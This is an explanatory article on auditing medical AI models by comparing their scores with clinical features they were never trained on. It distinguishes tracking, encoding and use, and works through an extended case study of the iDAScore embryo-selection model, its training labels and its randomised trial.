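# Checking whether a medical AI model's outputs follow clinical features it was never trained on

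## What the check is and what it is meant to show

Many medical AI models take in a raw image or signal and return a single number, such as the chance that an embryo will implant or that a patient will have a stroke. Developers train these models on past cases with a known result, and the models learn to use whatever in the input predicts that result. Clinicians have long read the same images and signals by looking at specific features, such as how evenly a cell divides, how wide an artery is, or how long one wave of a heart tracing lasts. Researchers often examine a model by comparing its outputs with these features on cases outside the training data. If the two correlate even though the model was never given the features, researchers usually take it as a good sign. Berntsen, Rimestad and colleagues (2022) concluded from such a result, in *Robust and generalizable embryo selection based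 on artificial intelligence*, that their embryo model had indirectly learned which features matter for implantation, which is a stronger claim than a correlation alone supports.

### Hand-measured features and raw data

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin, and each beat produces a series of named waves. In the older kind of model, software finds where each wave begins and ends and measures its height, width and area. Attia, Lerman and Friedman (2021) had 245 such measurements for every recording in *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features*. A statistician can fit a formula that gives each measurement a weight, then read the weights to see what the formula has learned.

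A deep neural network takes the recording itself as input, which for a ten-second ECG can be 5,000 voltage readings from each of 12 leads. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights over many cases to bring the final number closer to the known result. Attia and colleagues studied two such networks, one for estimating a patient's age and one for sex. In both, the early layers reduce the recording to 640 numbers, and the last layers use those numbers to produce the estimate.

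Nobody chose what the 640 numbers stand for. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in networks that detect disease on chest X-rays, where the numbers feeding the last layer are unlabelled, so one cannot simply look up whether that layer uses, say, a patient's race. Training can make the 640 numbers represent any feature that lowers the model's error. This could be a feature from the cardiology textbook, one that no cardiologist has noticed, or a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as the make of the scanner.

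### The basic terms

Imagine a network that developers train on photographs of the back of the eye to estimate the chance of a stroke within five years.

| Term | Meaning | In the stroke example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number the model gives for a case | 0.12 for one patient's photograph |
| Outcome (training label) | What developers trained the model to predict | Whether the patient had a stroke within five years |
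| Annotated parameter | A clinical or biological feature that experts grade or software measures, and that was never a training target | The width of the arteries in the photograph |
| Representation | The numbers that one layer of the network computes for a case | The 500 numbers just before the last layer |
| Correlation | How closely two quantities rise and fall together across cases, from −1 to 1 | −0.4 between score and artery width: patients with narrower arteries tend to get higher scores |
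| AUC | The chance that a random case with the outcome gets a higher score than a random case without it | 0.80: the stroke patient scores higher in 80 of 100 such pairs |

Pearson's coefficient, the most familiar measure of correlation, measures how closely the points on a plot of one quantity against another fall on a straight line. *AI for prognostic assessment of diffuse large B‐cell lymphoma* uses it to compare a model's scores with the activity of genes in the tumour.

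The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) can be calculated by counting pairs. Suppose two patients who went on to have a stroke scored 0.30 and 0.12, and three who did not scored 0.20, 0.08 and 0.05. Pairing each stroke patient with each of the others gives six pairs. The stroke patient has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5. Researchers use AUC both for how well a model predicts its outcome and for how well a yes-or-no parameter can be read from a representation, so readers should check which one a given AUC refers to.

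Researchers run the check on cases that were kept out of the training data and that have both the outcome and the parameters recorded. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) calls these cases the auditing dataset.

### Tracking, encoding and using

To say that a model "has learned" a clinical feature can mean three things. The model's score tracks the feature if it varies with the feature across cases, which concerns only the outputs. The model encodes the feature if one can read the feature from the model's internal values. The model uses the feature if changing the feature, or the model's internal representation of it, changes the score.

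Suppose the stroke network relies mostly on age-related yellowing of the lens, which tints the photograph. An investigator with unlimited access might find the following.

| Parameter | Does the score track it? | Does the network encode it? | Does the network use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellowing of the lens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow arteries | Yes, because older people tend to have both | Yes | No: redrawing the arteries leaves the score where it was |
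| Left or right eye | No | Yes | No |
| A small bleed, present in 1 photograph in 2,000 | Barely, because so few cases have it | Yes | Yes: painting one in raises the score |

An eye specialist who relied only on correlations would wrongly report that the network had learned a textbook sign of vascular disease in the arteries, and would probably miss the bleed.

Something like the left-or-right case occurs in real networks. Attia and colleagues tried to recover each hand-measured ECG feature from the 640 numbers inside their age network, using a linear formula. The formula worked best for the average time between beats, which is equivalent to heart rate, with an R² of 0.835. R², or variance explained, is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted model predicts from others. Yet heart rate was almost unrelated to age in their patients, with an R² of 0.0009. They describe the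 network as using such features. Their result shows that heart rate can be recovered from the network's numbers, but not whether the age estimate would change if heart rate did.

A network can carry information that its task doesn't require. Glocker and colleagues explain why with an example of coloured shapes. Suppose a network computes two numbers for each item, *x* and *y*, where *x* + *y* determines the item's colour and *x* − *y* determines its shape. A network trained only on colour needs both numbers, so a new last layer can be fitted to read shape from them, even though shape plays no part in the colour decision. Information can also be present simply because it is in the picture. Rane and colleagues pasted an artificial microscope-lens artefact into skin photographs and found it in the early layers of a network trained without it, but not in the later layers.

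*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of how much encoding a characteristic can differ from using it. Kim and colleagues tested 24 patient characteristics in six general-purpose image networks. They could read a patient's sex from the representations with an AUC of 0.942. When they subtracted the part of the representation that sex predicts linearly and retrained a classifier for chest findings on what remained, the classifier's AUC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.018, the largest drop of the 24. The subtraction is incomplete, since a small neural network could still recover sex afterwards, and Kim and colleagues call their measure associational rather than causal. However, the ranking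 of characteristics held when they repeated the removal for five of them with a non-linear method.

The distinction between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses came into medicine from research on language models. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that a grammatical property can be recovered from a network's representations even when the network cannot use that property for its task. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) stated that being extractable is a necessary but not sufficient condition for being used. The same caution now appears in developers' own documents. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for drafting radiology reports, acknowledges that decoding a finding does not establish that the model uses it. The report adds a steering test, in which researchers shift the model's internal numbers along the direction associated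 with a finding and check whether the answer changes.

Information that drives a model's output must be somewhere in the network, but a particular probe applied in a particular place can fail to find it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision networks that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the internal values at an object patch changed the network's count, although a linear probe (a linear model trained to predict a parameter from a layer's representation) could read the count from those patches only weakly. In the final layers, the probe passed 90% accuracy, but the swap no longer had any effect. Whether a probe succeeds or fails is therefore only weak evidence of whether the network uses the parameter.

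### Why researchers run the check

One reason for the check is to see whether the model's scores are biologically plausible. If a model gives low scores to embryos with abnormal cell divisions, an embryologist can recognise why. Berntsen and colleagues mention an ongoing debate over whether computer-generated selection rules need a biological justification before clinics accept them.

A closely related purpose is to earn clinicians' trust. Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, observe that doctors have tended to prefer simpler algorithms they could interpret to better neural networks, and that doctors are responsible for the diagnosis whichever they use. *RoentMod* attributes the slow adoption of chest X-ray models partly to the models reaching decisions differently from humans, in ways that may be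 hard to explain. *Mining the interpretable prognostic features from pathological image of intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma*, on a cancer of the bile ducts, reports that pathologists could understand most of the features behind the model's predictions, and argues that this should help persuade clinical users. Confusing tracking with use does the most damage here, because a familiar feature reassures people whether or not the model uses it.

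Researchers also use the check to look for shortcuts. They test whether the model's outputs follow variables that should be irrelevant, such as hospital or scanner, and hope to find no relationship. Concern about shortcuts is reasonable, since Dartmouth Health researchers got networks to "predict" from knee X-rays whether people abstained from beer.

The remaining motive is discovery, which Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026) distinguish from checking trustworthiness in *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*. They trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in stained slides of pancreas from 100 living donors, a task that pathologists cannot do reliably, and then measured the structures the networks gave weight to. Donors with diabetes had larger clusters of fat cells and smaller islets, the clumps of tissue that make insulin. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify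 a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examined a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. It traced most of the network's performance to nine internal features, all strongly correlated with fragment length. Earlier work had tied the disease to chemical marks on the DNA but had not looked systematically at length. A simple model built from fragment lengths alone reached an AUC of 0.78 in a separate group of 25 people. Because the group was so small, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 0.95, and Goodfire concedes that length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

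### Accuracy, heat maps and models that learn the features directly

High accuracy does not make the check unnecessary. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on chest X-rays with different parts blanked out. For fluid around the lungs, every version reached an AUC of at least 0.85, including the one trained on images with a rectangle covering the lungs blanked out. Networks trained on whole images did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone. Some of this performance may be legitimate, since the fluid can be visible outside the outline of the lungs, but the AUC does not show which part of the image the information came from. Conversely, a score may follow an expert's grades closely but predict the outcome badly if the grades themselves are poor predictors.

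Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most affected the score. Klein and colleagues note that they show where these regions are, but not why they matter. For example, Sourget and colleagues ran a glaucoma experiment using a network trained on cut-outs of the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the disc's proportions, but its overall size is not a sign of disease. Slightly enlarging the cut-outs for only one group of patients raised the AUC to 1.0, so the network was responding to size, even though a heat map centred on the disc would have looked right.

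Maps are good for suggesting what to measure. Hicks and colleagues had a network that distinguished men's ECGs from women's with 89% accuracy, and its maps highlighted the QRS complex, the sharp spike of each beat. They then fitted a simple formula to measurements of that spike, and it reached 73% accuracy. The measured features account for part of the network's success, but the maps alone could not have shown how much.

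The check also differs from training a model on the experts' features. Hicks and colleagues did that as well, training networks to match reference values for the standard ECG intervals. For one of these, the QT interval, the networks' outputs differed from the reference by about 3 milliseconds on average. Concept bottleneck models estimate named features and then compute the outcome from those estimates, so the features enter the decision by design. Agreement can show what a model learned on its own only if its developers kept the parameter out of training.

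### The order of work

The steps that need the least access to the model come first. Those up to ruling out proxies need only scores and annotations, so an outsider can carry them out on a commercial product without seeing the code. Reading the layers requires access to the network itself, and intervening on the image requires at least being able to run the model on altered images.

1. Choose the parameters, and confirm that the model never received them in training.
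2. Measure how closely the score follows each one.
3. Explain the score jointly, by predicting it from all the parameters at once. Parameters overlap, and some of the score will usually be left over.
4. Rule out proxies, meaning other features that vary with the parameter and could produce the same correlation. In the stroke example this means comparing narrow and wide arteries among people with equally yellow lenses.
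5. Look inside, and try to read the parameter from the representation.
6. Intervene: alter the parameter in the image, or its trace in the network, and record whether the score moves.

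## Embryo scores compared with embryologists' annotations

The commercial embryo score iDAScore is a good extended example because researchers have taken it through most of the steps from training to clinical use. The company Vitrolife built it and sells it for use with its own incubators. Its developers compared the score with features that embryologists grade by hand, and clinics in Rome and Guangdong later did the same. A randomised trial then tested whether choosing embryos by the score leads to as many pregnancies as the usual method.

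During in-vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors collect eggs from a woman's ovaries and laboratory staff fertilise them by mixing them with sperm or injecting one sperm into each egg. The embryos grow in an incubator for about five or six days. An embryologist then chooses one to transfer to the uterus, freezes other promising ones for later attempts and discards the rest. A better choice means fewer failed transfers and a shorter wait for pregnancy.

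### What embryologists record

A time-lapse incubator photographs each embryo every 10 to 15 minutes, so staff can follow its development without removing it. They note how many hours after insemination the embryo reaches each stage. It first has two, three and five cells at t2, t3 and t5, and becomes a full blastocyst, a ball of cells around a fluid-filled cavity, at tB. He, Ke and colleagues (2026) recorded typical values of about 25 hours for t2, 36 for t3, 49 for t5 and 101 for tB in 210 good blastocysts at a hospital in Guangdong, China (*Correlation between artificial intelligence-based IDAScore and embryo morphokinetic parameters*).

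A dividing cell normally produces two cells, but in direct cleavage it produces three or more, so the embryo's cell count rises sooner than usual. Berntsen and colleagues count a direct cleavage from one cell to three if t3 comes less than five hours after the pronuclei, which hold the DNA of the egg and the sperm, fade from view. They count one from two cells to five if t5 comes less than five hours after t3. In the Guangdong blastocysts, the gap between t3 and t5 was typically more than 13 hours. Several older scoring systems exclude embryos with direct cleavage or give them lower scores.

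Embryologists also grade the two parts of a blastocyst from A to C. The inner cell mass is the clump of cells that becomes the fetus, and the trophectoderm is the outer layer that forms much of the placenta. At the Rome clinic described in *Towards Automation in IVF* (Cimadomo, Chiappetta and colleagues, 2023), an A for the inner cell mass means many tightly packed cells, and a C means a few poor cells that are hard to make out. An A for the trophectoderm means a cohesive layer of many cells. The common Gardner system puts a number for the blastocyst's expansion before the two letters, so 4AA is a well-expanded blastocyst with an A for both parts.

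Experts often disagree about which embryo is best. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026) cites a study in which ten experienced embryologists each picked one embryo in each of 100 cases. All ten agreed in only half of the cases.

### How Vitrolife trained the score

Berntsen and colleagues from Vitrolife, the Sydney company Harrison AI and Aarhus University collected time-lapse films of 115,832 embryos from 18 clinics. The clinics had transferred 14,644 of these, of which 4,337 led to a fetal heartbeat on ultrasound after seven weeks and 10,307 did not. Embryologists had discarded the other 101,188, including 1,610 with abnormal chromosomes. The team left out another 23,002 embryos that were still frozen and had no outcome yet.

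The network takes 128 images of an embryo, one for each hour from 12 to 140 hours after insemination. It receives no timings, grades or patient information. It has two outputs, one for the chance of a fetal heartbeat and one for whether an embryologist discarded the embryo. The score is the heartbeat output, rescaled to run from 1.0 to 9.9.

The team kept 17,249 embryos (15%) out of training as a test set, including 2,212 that clinics had transferred. They split the data by embryo, not by patient, so a test embryo could have siblings in the training data. Among the transferred embryos, the score separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.69). Among all test embryos, the AUC was 0.95.

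These figures differ because they were calculated on different groups of embryos. Clinics transfer only embryos that look good, and it is hard to tell which of those will implant. The larger group also includes embryos that stopped growing after a few divisions, which are easy to recognise as poor. About nine in ten of the embryos counted as failures in the 0.95 figure were never transferred, so that figure mostly measures how often a successful embryo scored higher than one an embryologist had discarded.

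### Comparing scores with the annotations

Staff at most of the clinics had annotated some of their embryos, so the team could compare scores with timings and grades in the test set.

| Annotated parameter | Test embryos | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cleavage, all embryos | 5,305 | None; two cells to five; one cell to three | Average score falls in that order, and all groups differ (p < 0.0001) |
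| Direct cleavage, blastocysts only | 2,046 | Same three | Embryos with none differ from both other groups (p < 0.0001); no significant difference between the two kinds (p = 0.18) |
| Time to blastocyst (tB) | 2,447 | Under 100 hours; 100–105; 105–110; 110–115; over 115 | Average score falls as tB rises, and all groups differ (p < 0.0001) |
| Inner cell mass and trophectoderm grades | 1,636 | A, B and C | Average score falls with the grade, and the grades differ (p < 0.0001) |

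The p-values come from the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon test, which ranks embryos by score and tests whether one group tends to rank higher than another. Berntsen and colleagues describe the results as correlations, but they report group averages and p-values, not correlation coefficients. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. It does not measure how closely the score follows the grade, because in a sample of 1,636 embryos even a weak relationship can give p < 0.0001.

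Among all embryos, those that cleaved directly from one cell to three scored lower than those that cleaved directly from two to five. Among embryos that reached the blastocyst stage, this difference was not significant, and both kinds of direct cleavage lowered the score by less. Berntsen and colleagues connect this with a hypothesis that some embryos correct early division errors and have a relatively good chance of implanting if they become blastocysts.

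Less interesting explanations are also possible. Direct cleavage may make an embryo more likely to stop growing, and the network could give a low score to any embryo that stops, whatever the cause. The difference between the two kinds would then shrink in a comparison of only blastocysts. That comparison also has fewer embryos, so it could have missed a modest difference, and its p-value of 0.18 does not show that the two kinds score the same.

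The annotated embryos are also not a random sample of the whole. Two of the 18 clinics annotated none of their embryos, and one clinic supplied more than a quarter of all annotated embryos in the full dataset.

### Expert judgement in the training labels

In the paper's discussion, the authors write that the model "apparently indirectly learned features that correlate with" the annotated parameters, which is close to what the comparisons show. In the conclusion, they make the stronger claim mentioned earlier, that the model has indirectly learned which features matter. In support, they stress that they never trained the model on any of these parameters.

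That is true of the inputs and the named outputs, but the training labels included embryologists' opinions of the embryos. The team labelled every discarded embryo as a failure, as though a clinic had transferred it and no pregnancy had followed. Discarded embryos made up 40% of the cases sampled in training, successful transfers 50% and failed transfers 10%. Four out of five failures in training were therefore labelled that way because an embryologist had rejected the embryo.

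Embryologists reject embryos partly because of the features in the table. Berntsen and colleagues report that the clinics' selection methods included Gardner grades and KIDScore D5, an older Vitrolife formula that uses t2, t3, t5, tB and both blastocyst grades. Suppose a clinic discards every blastocyst with a trophectoderm grade of C. Its training data will contain many of these embryos, all labelled as failures, even if some would have implanted. A network trained on those labels will learn to give such embryos low scores. A later comparison will find that the score follows the trophectoderm grade, but the network may have learned this from the clinic's policy rather than from pregnancy outcomes.

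The network's second output makes this more likely. It is trained directly to predict whether an embryologist discarded the embryo, and it shares its internal layers with the heartbeat output.

The labels may still be mostly right, since many discarded embryos had stopped developing and could not have implanted. The labels are less certain for embryos that were growing but looked poor. Cimadomo and colleagues note that blastocysts with low grades sometimes have normal chromosomes and do implant.

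Berntsen and colleagues partly answered this question by trying three mixtures of training cases before training the final model. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the training data serves once as the test set.

| Training cases | AUC, transferred embryos | AUC, all embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred only, 30% successes | 0.680 | 0.903 |
| Transferred only, 50% successes | 0.686 | 0.907 |
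| 50% successes, 10% failed transfers, 40% discards | 0.687 | 0.954 |

The models trained without discarded embryos did as well on transferred embryos as the model trained with discarded ones. They also reached an AUC of about 0.90 on all embryos, so they ranked most discarded embryos below the successful ones. This is the paper's best evidence that a network can learn something like an embryologist's judgement from real outcomes.

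But the team did not repeat the comparisons with direct cleavage, tB and blastocyst grades for these models. Every result in the earlier table comes from the final model, whose training included the discarded embryos. A model could achieve a high AUC on all embryos mainly by recognising those that had stopped growing, even if it could not tell an A from a B. The authors warn that a model trained without such embryos will behave unpredictably on them.

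The team could easily run a model trained only on transferred embryos on the same 1,636 graded blastocysts and see whether the average scores still fall from grade A to grade C. They could just as easily restrict the existing comparison to transferred embryos. At least 1,094 of the graded blastocysts were transferred, since that many had the grades needed for a comparison with KIDScore D5. The restricted comparison would show whether the score follows the grades among embryos that experts had already accepted, although the model would still have been trained on discarded ones.

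### Version 2.0 and a clinic outside the training data

*Development and validation of deep learning based embryo selection* (Lassen, Kragh and colleagues, 2023) describes the next version of iDAScore. All five authors worked for Vitrolife. They used 181,428 embryos from 22 clinics and again labelled the 147,741 that embryologists had discarded as failures. This time, discards and failed transfers appeared equally often in training. The team also kept all embryos from the same treatment together, in either the training data or the test data. For embryos incubated for five days or more, the AUC was 0.707 among transferred embryos and 0.954 among all embryos.

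Their comparison with the annotations is more informative than group averages because it includes outcomes. They grouped embryos with similar timings, such as all those with t2 between 27.5 and 32.5 hours, and compared the share that implanted with the share the model predicted would implant. They did this for six timings and intervals, using predictions made 44, 68 and 116 hours after insemination. The predicted rate often fell within the confidence interval of the actual rate, although the model somewhat overestimated the rate for embryos with extreme timings.

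This design can detect whether a score falls too steeply, or not steeply enough, as development slows. However, the "actual" rate also depends on embryologists' decisions. Clinics had transferred few embryos with unusual timings, so Lassen and colleagues added the discarded ones and assumed that none would have implanted. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, but argue that it is unlikely to bias the comparison because they calibrated the model on the same assumption. The shared assumption makes the two rates comparable, but it also means that if embryologists discard nearly all embryos with a certain timing, both rates will be low even if many of those embryos could have implanted.

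Version 2.0 also includes a network that Vitrolife trained specifically to recognise direct cleavage, so part of the comparison is unsuitable as evidence of indirect learning. For embryos on day 2 or 3, a formula combines this network's output with that of a second network, which predicts implantation. If these embryos' scores follow direct cleavage, this is at least partly because the developers built it in. The score for day 5 and later has no such component. Lassen and colleagues conclude only that the model has learned either the timings or other features that correlate strongly with them.

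Cimadomo and colleagues, including Berntsen and others from Vitrolife, tested version 1.0 at a private clinic in Rome that had supplied no training data. They scored 3,604 blastocysts retrospectively, so the scores could not influence the embryologists' grades. Two senior embryologists graded each blastocyst, and a third decided when they disagreed.

| Parameter | Average score |
|---|---|
| Inner cell mass A, B, C | 7.5, 5.6, 4.4 |
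| Trophectoderm A, B, C | 7.5, 5.9, 4.3 |
| Ready for biopsy on day 5, 6, 7 | 8.2, 5.6, 3.9 |

The standard deviation within each group was between 1.4 and 1.9 points, so the average A-grade embryo scored well over one standard deviation above the average C-grade embryo. The relationship reported by Vitrolife therefore holds in a clinic that the network was not trained on. The result cannot show where the relationship came from, because the model and the discard labels it was trained on are the same.

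When the two parts of a blastocyst had different grades, the score followed the trophectoderm grade more closely. Blastocysts with a C for inner cell mass and a B for trophectoderm averaged 5.1, against 4.6 for the reverse. Cimadomo and colleagues take this as support for earlier research in which the trophectoderm was the better predictor of implantation. It may equally reflect how embryologists choose between embryos. The Rome clinic ranks blastocysts of similar quality and speed by trophectoderm grade, and other clinics may have applied similar rules when deciding which embryos to discard.

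### Holding the grade fixed

He and colleagues, who worked at the Guangdong hospital and list no affiliation with Vitrolife, selected embryos that had all received the same grade by eye. They then asked whether those with higher scores had developed differently. Because the embryos all had the same grade, differences in grade could not explain any relationship between score and timing.

The study included 102 embryos transferred on day 3, all with eight cells and the top grade, and 210 frozen blastocysts, all graded 4AA. All the patients were under 35. iDAScore version 2.0 scored both sets, and in each, embryos with higher scores had developed faster. Among the blastocysts, the average time to full blastocyst (tB) was 98.1 hours in the higher-scoring group and 103.5 hours in the lower-scoring group. Among the day-3 embryos, the higher-scoring group reached five cells about three hours earlier.

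He and colleagues report splitting the groups at the median score. A median should put about half of the cases on each side, but the day-3 groups contain 27 and 75 embryos. The cut-off fell between 5.7 and 5.8. Three quarters of the higher group scored about 6.4 or more, which is more than half of all 102 embryos, so the true median must be at least about 6.4. They give no other reason for the cut-off, and with only 27 embryos in the lower group, moving it could change which timings reach significance. The blastocyst groups, with 98 and 112 embryos, are close enough to equal that tied scores could account for the difference.

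All the blastocysts were supposed to be 4AA, but the paper's comparison of the two groups includes many B grades.

| Share graded B | Lower-scoring group | Higher-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Inner cell mass | 22 of 98 (22.4%) | 9 of 112 (8.0%) |
| Trophectoderm | 30 of 98 (30.6%) | 9 of 112 (8.0%) |

He and colleagues explain that the blastocysts all received A grades in a conventional assessment of still images, but that the time-lapse system graded some of them B. When they entered the timings and grades together into a regression, only tB and the trophectoderm grade still predicted a high score. Each extra hour of tB multiplied the odds of being in the higher-scoring group by 0.78. An A for trophectoderm multiplied the odds by 4.2 (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.9).

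The study therefore did not hold the grade fixed for blastocysts. The score seems to follow differences in the trophectoderm that a quick look at still images missed, which could count in its favour. But the second set of grades came from a time-lapse system that Vitrolife also makes, so it is not a fully independent standard. The relationship with tB is more convincing, because it remained after the regression accounted for the trophectoderm grade. He and colleagues write, much as Berntsen does, that the model "implicitly recognizes the predictive importance of these parameters", but their design compares scores with timings and cannot show what the model recognises.

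### From correlation to clinical use

A score that follows the grades embryologists already use may be a faster and more consistent way of applying them. This agreement does not show that using the score will lead to better embryo choices, and the more closely the score reproduces the grades, the less it can add to them.

In Vitrolife's own figures for the 1,094 transferred embryos with full annotations, iDAScore had an AUC of 0.67 and KIDScore D5 had 0.66, which is not a significant difference. *Assessment of artificial intelligence model and manual morphokinetic annotation system* (Papamentzelopoulou, Prifti and colleagues, 2024), a study by an Athens clinic and its academic collaborators, found that the two scores correlated strongly across 91 treatments. After adjusting for the woman's age and the number of blastocysts, KIDScore still predicted live birth (p = 0.010), while iDAScore fell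 just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). The study is too small to show that either score is better, and most of the women received two embryos at once, which makes it harder to connect a birth with a particular score.

These comparisons pool embryos from many patients, but a clinic also needs to rank the embryos of one patient. Lassen and colleagues also compared embryos within each treatment. In 83% to 86% of treatments, depending on the woman's age, the embryo with the highest score had implanted. However, they excluded treatments in which no embryo implanted, and they included discarded embryos in the comparison. An implanted embryo, which embryologists had chosen, was therefore often compared with embryos they had rejected.

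A score can correlate with the right features and still be of little help, as happened at one clinic in the version 2.0 data. This clinic routinely tested embryos' chromosomes and transferred only euploid embryos, which have the normal number. Among the transferred embryos, iDAScore had an AUC of 0.516, barely better than chance. It was better at distinguishing the clinic's 178 euploid embryos from its 269 abnormal ones, with an AUC of 0.68. Lassen and colleagues say that any score that correlates with euploidy should be expected to perform worse when only euploid embryos are transferred. Selntigia, Maresca and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models*, a review by doctors at a fertility group in Rome, suggest that the score may mainly pick up features related to abnormal chromosomes. Such features can predict little once a clinic has excluded the abnormal embryos.

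The Rome data fit this explanation less well. Cimadomo and colleagues followed 808 transfers of euploid embryos. Version 1.0 predicted live birth with an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.64 for the embryologists' grades. The Rome clinic transferred euploid embryos of every grade, which left more variation for a score to detect. The 0.516 was also the lowest figure among 22 clinics, and the lowest of many estimates tends to be low partly by chance, although this one differed significantly from six of the others. Selntigia and colleagues' conclusion that the score has negligible value among euploid embryos is therefore too strong.

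It is also unclear how much the rankings would change if the model were retrained. Berntsen and colleagues retrained their network 12 times, each time leaving out one clinic and testing on it. The AUCs for transferred embryos ranged from 0.60 to 0.75, which is reasonable evidence that the method does not depend on the habits of one clinic. But they compared these models only by AUC. Two models can have the same AUC, and the same average scores for grades A, B and C, and still rank different embryos first for the same patient. Testing for this would require scoring the same patients' embryos with several retrained models and counting how often the top-ranked embryo changes.

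Before the randomised trial, the best indication of how the score would perform in practice came from a simulation by Cimadomo and colleagues. It covered 202 treatments with at least two euploid blastocysts and at least one live birth. Following the score would have led to a birth sooner in 15% of cases and delayed it in 3%. The score and the embryologists did equally well in 52%.

In the remaining 29% there was no way to tell, because the embryologists' choice had led to a birth and nobody had transferred the embryo that the score preferred. The authors point out that this favours the score, since every mistake by the embryologists was visible while many possible mistakes by the score were not. Kragh and Karstoft (2021), in *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*, had already complained that researchers often use retrospective data to claim that AI outperforms embryologists, without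 mentioning bias. Kragh worked at Vitrolife and was an author of both iDAScore papers.

*Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) reports the randomised trial, which enrolled 1,066 women under 42 at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. Each woman had at least two early blastocysts on day 5. An embryologist first chose the best embryo using a standard set of rules based on Gardner grades. The trial then randomly assigned each woman to receive either that embryo or the one with the highest score from version 1 of iDAScore. Vitrolife funded the trial, and its employees helped design it and write the paper, while independent organisations collected and analysed the data.

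| Outcome | iDAScore | Standard grading |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical pregnancy | 248 of 533 (46.5%) | 257 of 533 (48.2%) |
| Live birth | 212 of 533 (39.8%) | 232 of 533 (43.5%) |
| Average time to assess a patient's embryos | 21 seconds | 208 seconds |

The trial was designed to show that the score was no more than five percentage points worse than standard grading. The pregnancy rate was 1.7 points lower with the score, with a confidence interval from 7.7 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The trial therefore could not rule out a loss of more than five points, but it did not show that the score was worse either. Pregnancy rates in both groups were well above the 35.4% that the planners had expected, which made the trial less able to settle the question. The authors estimate that settling it would take a trial of about 7,800 women.

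In the iDAScore group, the embryo selected by score was also the embryologist's choice for 344 of 523 women (65.8%), roughly as expected if the score follows the grades. The score could therefore have made a difference for only about a third of the women. If the whole 1.7-point difference arose among them, it would be about five points in that third, with a very wide margin of error.

The results also varied with the kind of transfer. When clinics froze all the embryos and transferred one later, 49.5% of women in the iDAScore group became pregnant, against 61.3% with standard grading. In fresh transfers, the rate was slightly higher in the iDAScore group, at 48.1% against 44.5%. Illingworth and colleagues have no firm explanation and say the frozen result could be due to chance. The comparisons with timings and grades gave no reason to expect the frozen result.

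In their discussion, Illingworth and colleagues still interpret the earlier correlations as a sign that the model focuses on image features much as embryologists do. Dirican similarly suggests that the correlations show the model learned recognisable features of development rather than spurious patterns specific to a clinic. But a score can reflect both. Berntsen and colleagues' test on clinics left out of training is much better evidence of whether the model relies on clinic-specific patterns.

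KIDScore's developers built it from the annotated parameters, but Illingworth and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial in which choosing embryos by KIDScore did not change the rate of ongoing pregnancy compared with standard grading. A correlation between another score and these parameters is therefore not enough reason to expect that using that score will lead to more pregnancies.

Vitrolife presented the iDAScore trial under the title *iDAScore for embryo selection: First RCT confirms deep-learning AI effectiveness*, in a talk about saving laboratory time. iDAScore does save time, and a consistent method may be useful because experts often disagree. Dirican's review, published in June 2026, still counts this as the only published randomised trial of deep-learning embryo selection. It recommends that clinics use such scores to save work, not to improve fertility. It adds that if a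 patient eventually has all her viable embryos transferred, ranking them differently changes the order of transfer but not her total chance of a birth.

The British regulator rates time-lapse imaging as making no difference to the results of treatment, whether or not a clinic adds AI, according to *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026). Some British clinics still charge patients for it.

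## Choosing the parameters and confirming that the model was not taught them

Much of the doubt about iDAScore's correlations comes from choices people made before calculating them, such as labelling discarded embryos as failures. Researchers planning a new check can avoid many of these problems by first deciding which parameters to compare and finding out how the model could have learned them from people.

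### Parameters linked to the outcome and visible in the input

A parameter is worth including if earlier research, done without the model, links it to the outcome. Berntsen and colleagues chose well in this respect, since several studies had already connected the time to blastocyst and both blastocyst grades with implantation.

The parameter must also be visible in the model's input. Version 1.0 of iDAScore receives only one image an hour, in a single focal plane. Hourly images are frequent enough to show direct cleavage, given its five-hour limit, but too infrequent to measure the interval between three cells and four. The median interval was about 0.4 hours in the blastocysts that He and colleagues timed, so hourly images would miss the three-cell stage about 60% of the time in an embryo with that interval. If the score still followed the interval closely, it would more likely be responding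 to some other feature that varies with it. The network never receives the woman's age either, so a correlation with age would have to come from something visible in the images.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a variable that should show no relationship if nothing has gone wrong. The idea comes from laboratory experiments, in which researchers leave out the key ingredient and confirm that the effect disappears. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives epidemiologists two conditions for a valid negative control. The variable must have no causal connection with the exposure or outcome under study, and must be subject to the same biases as the variable it replaces.

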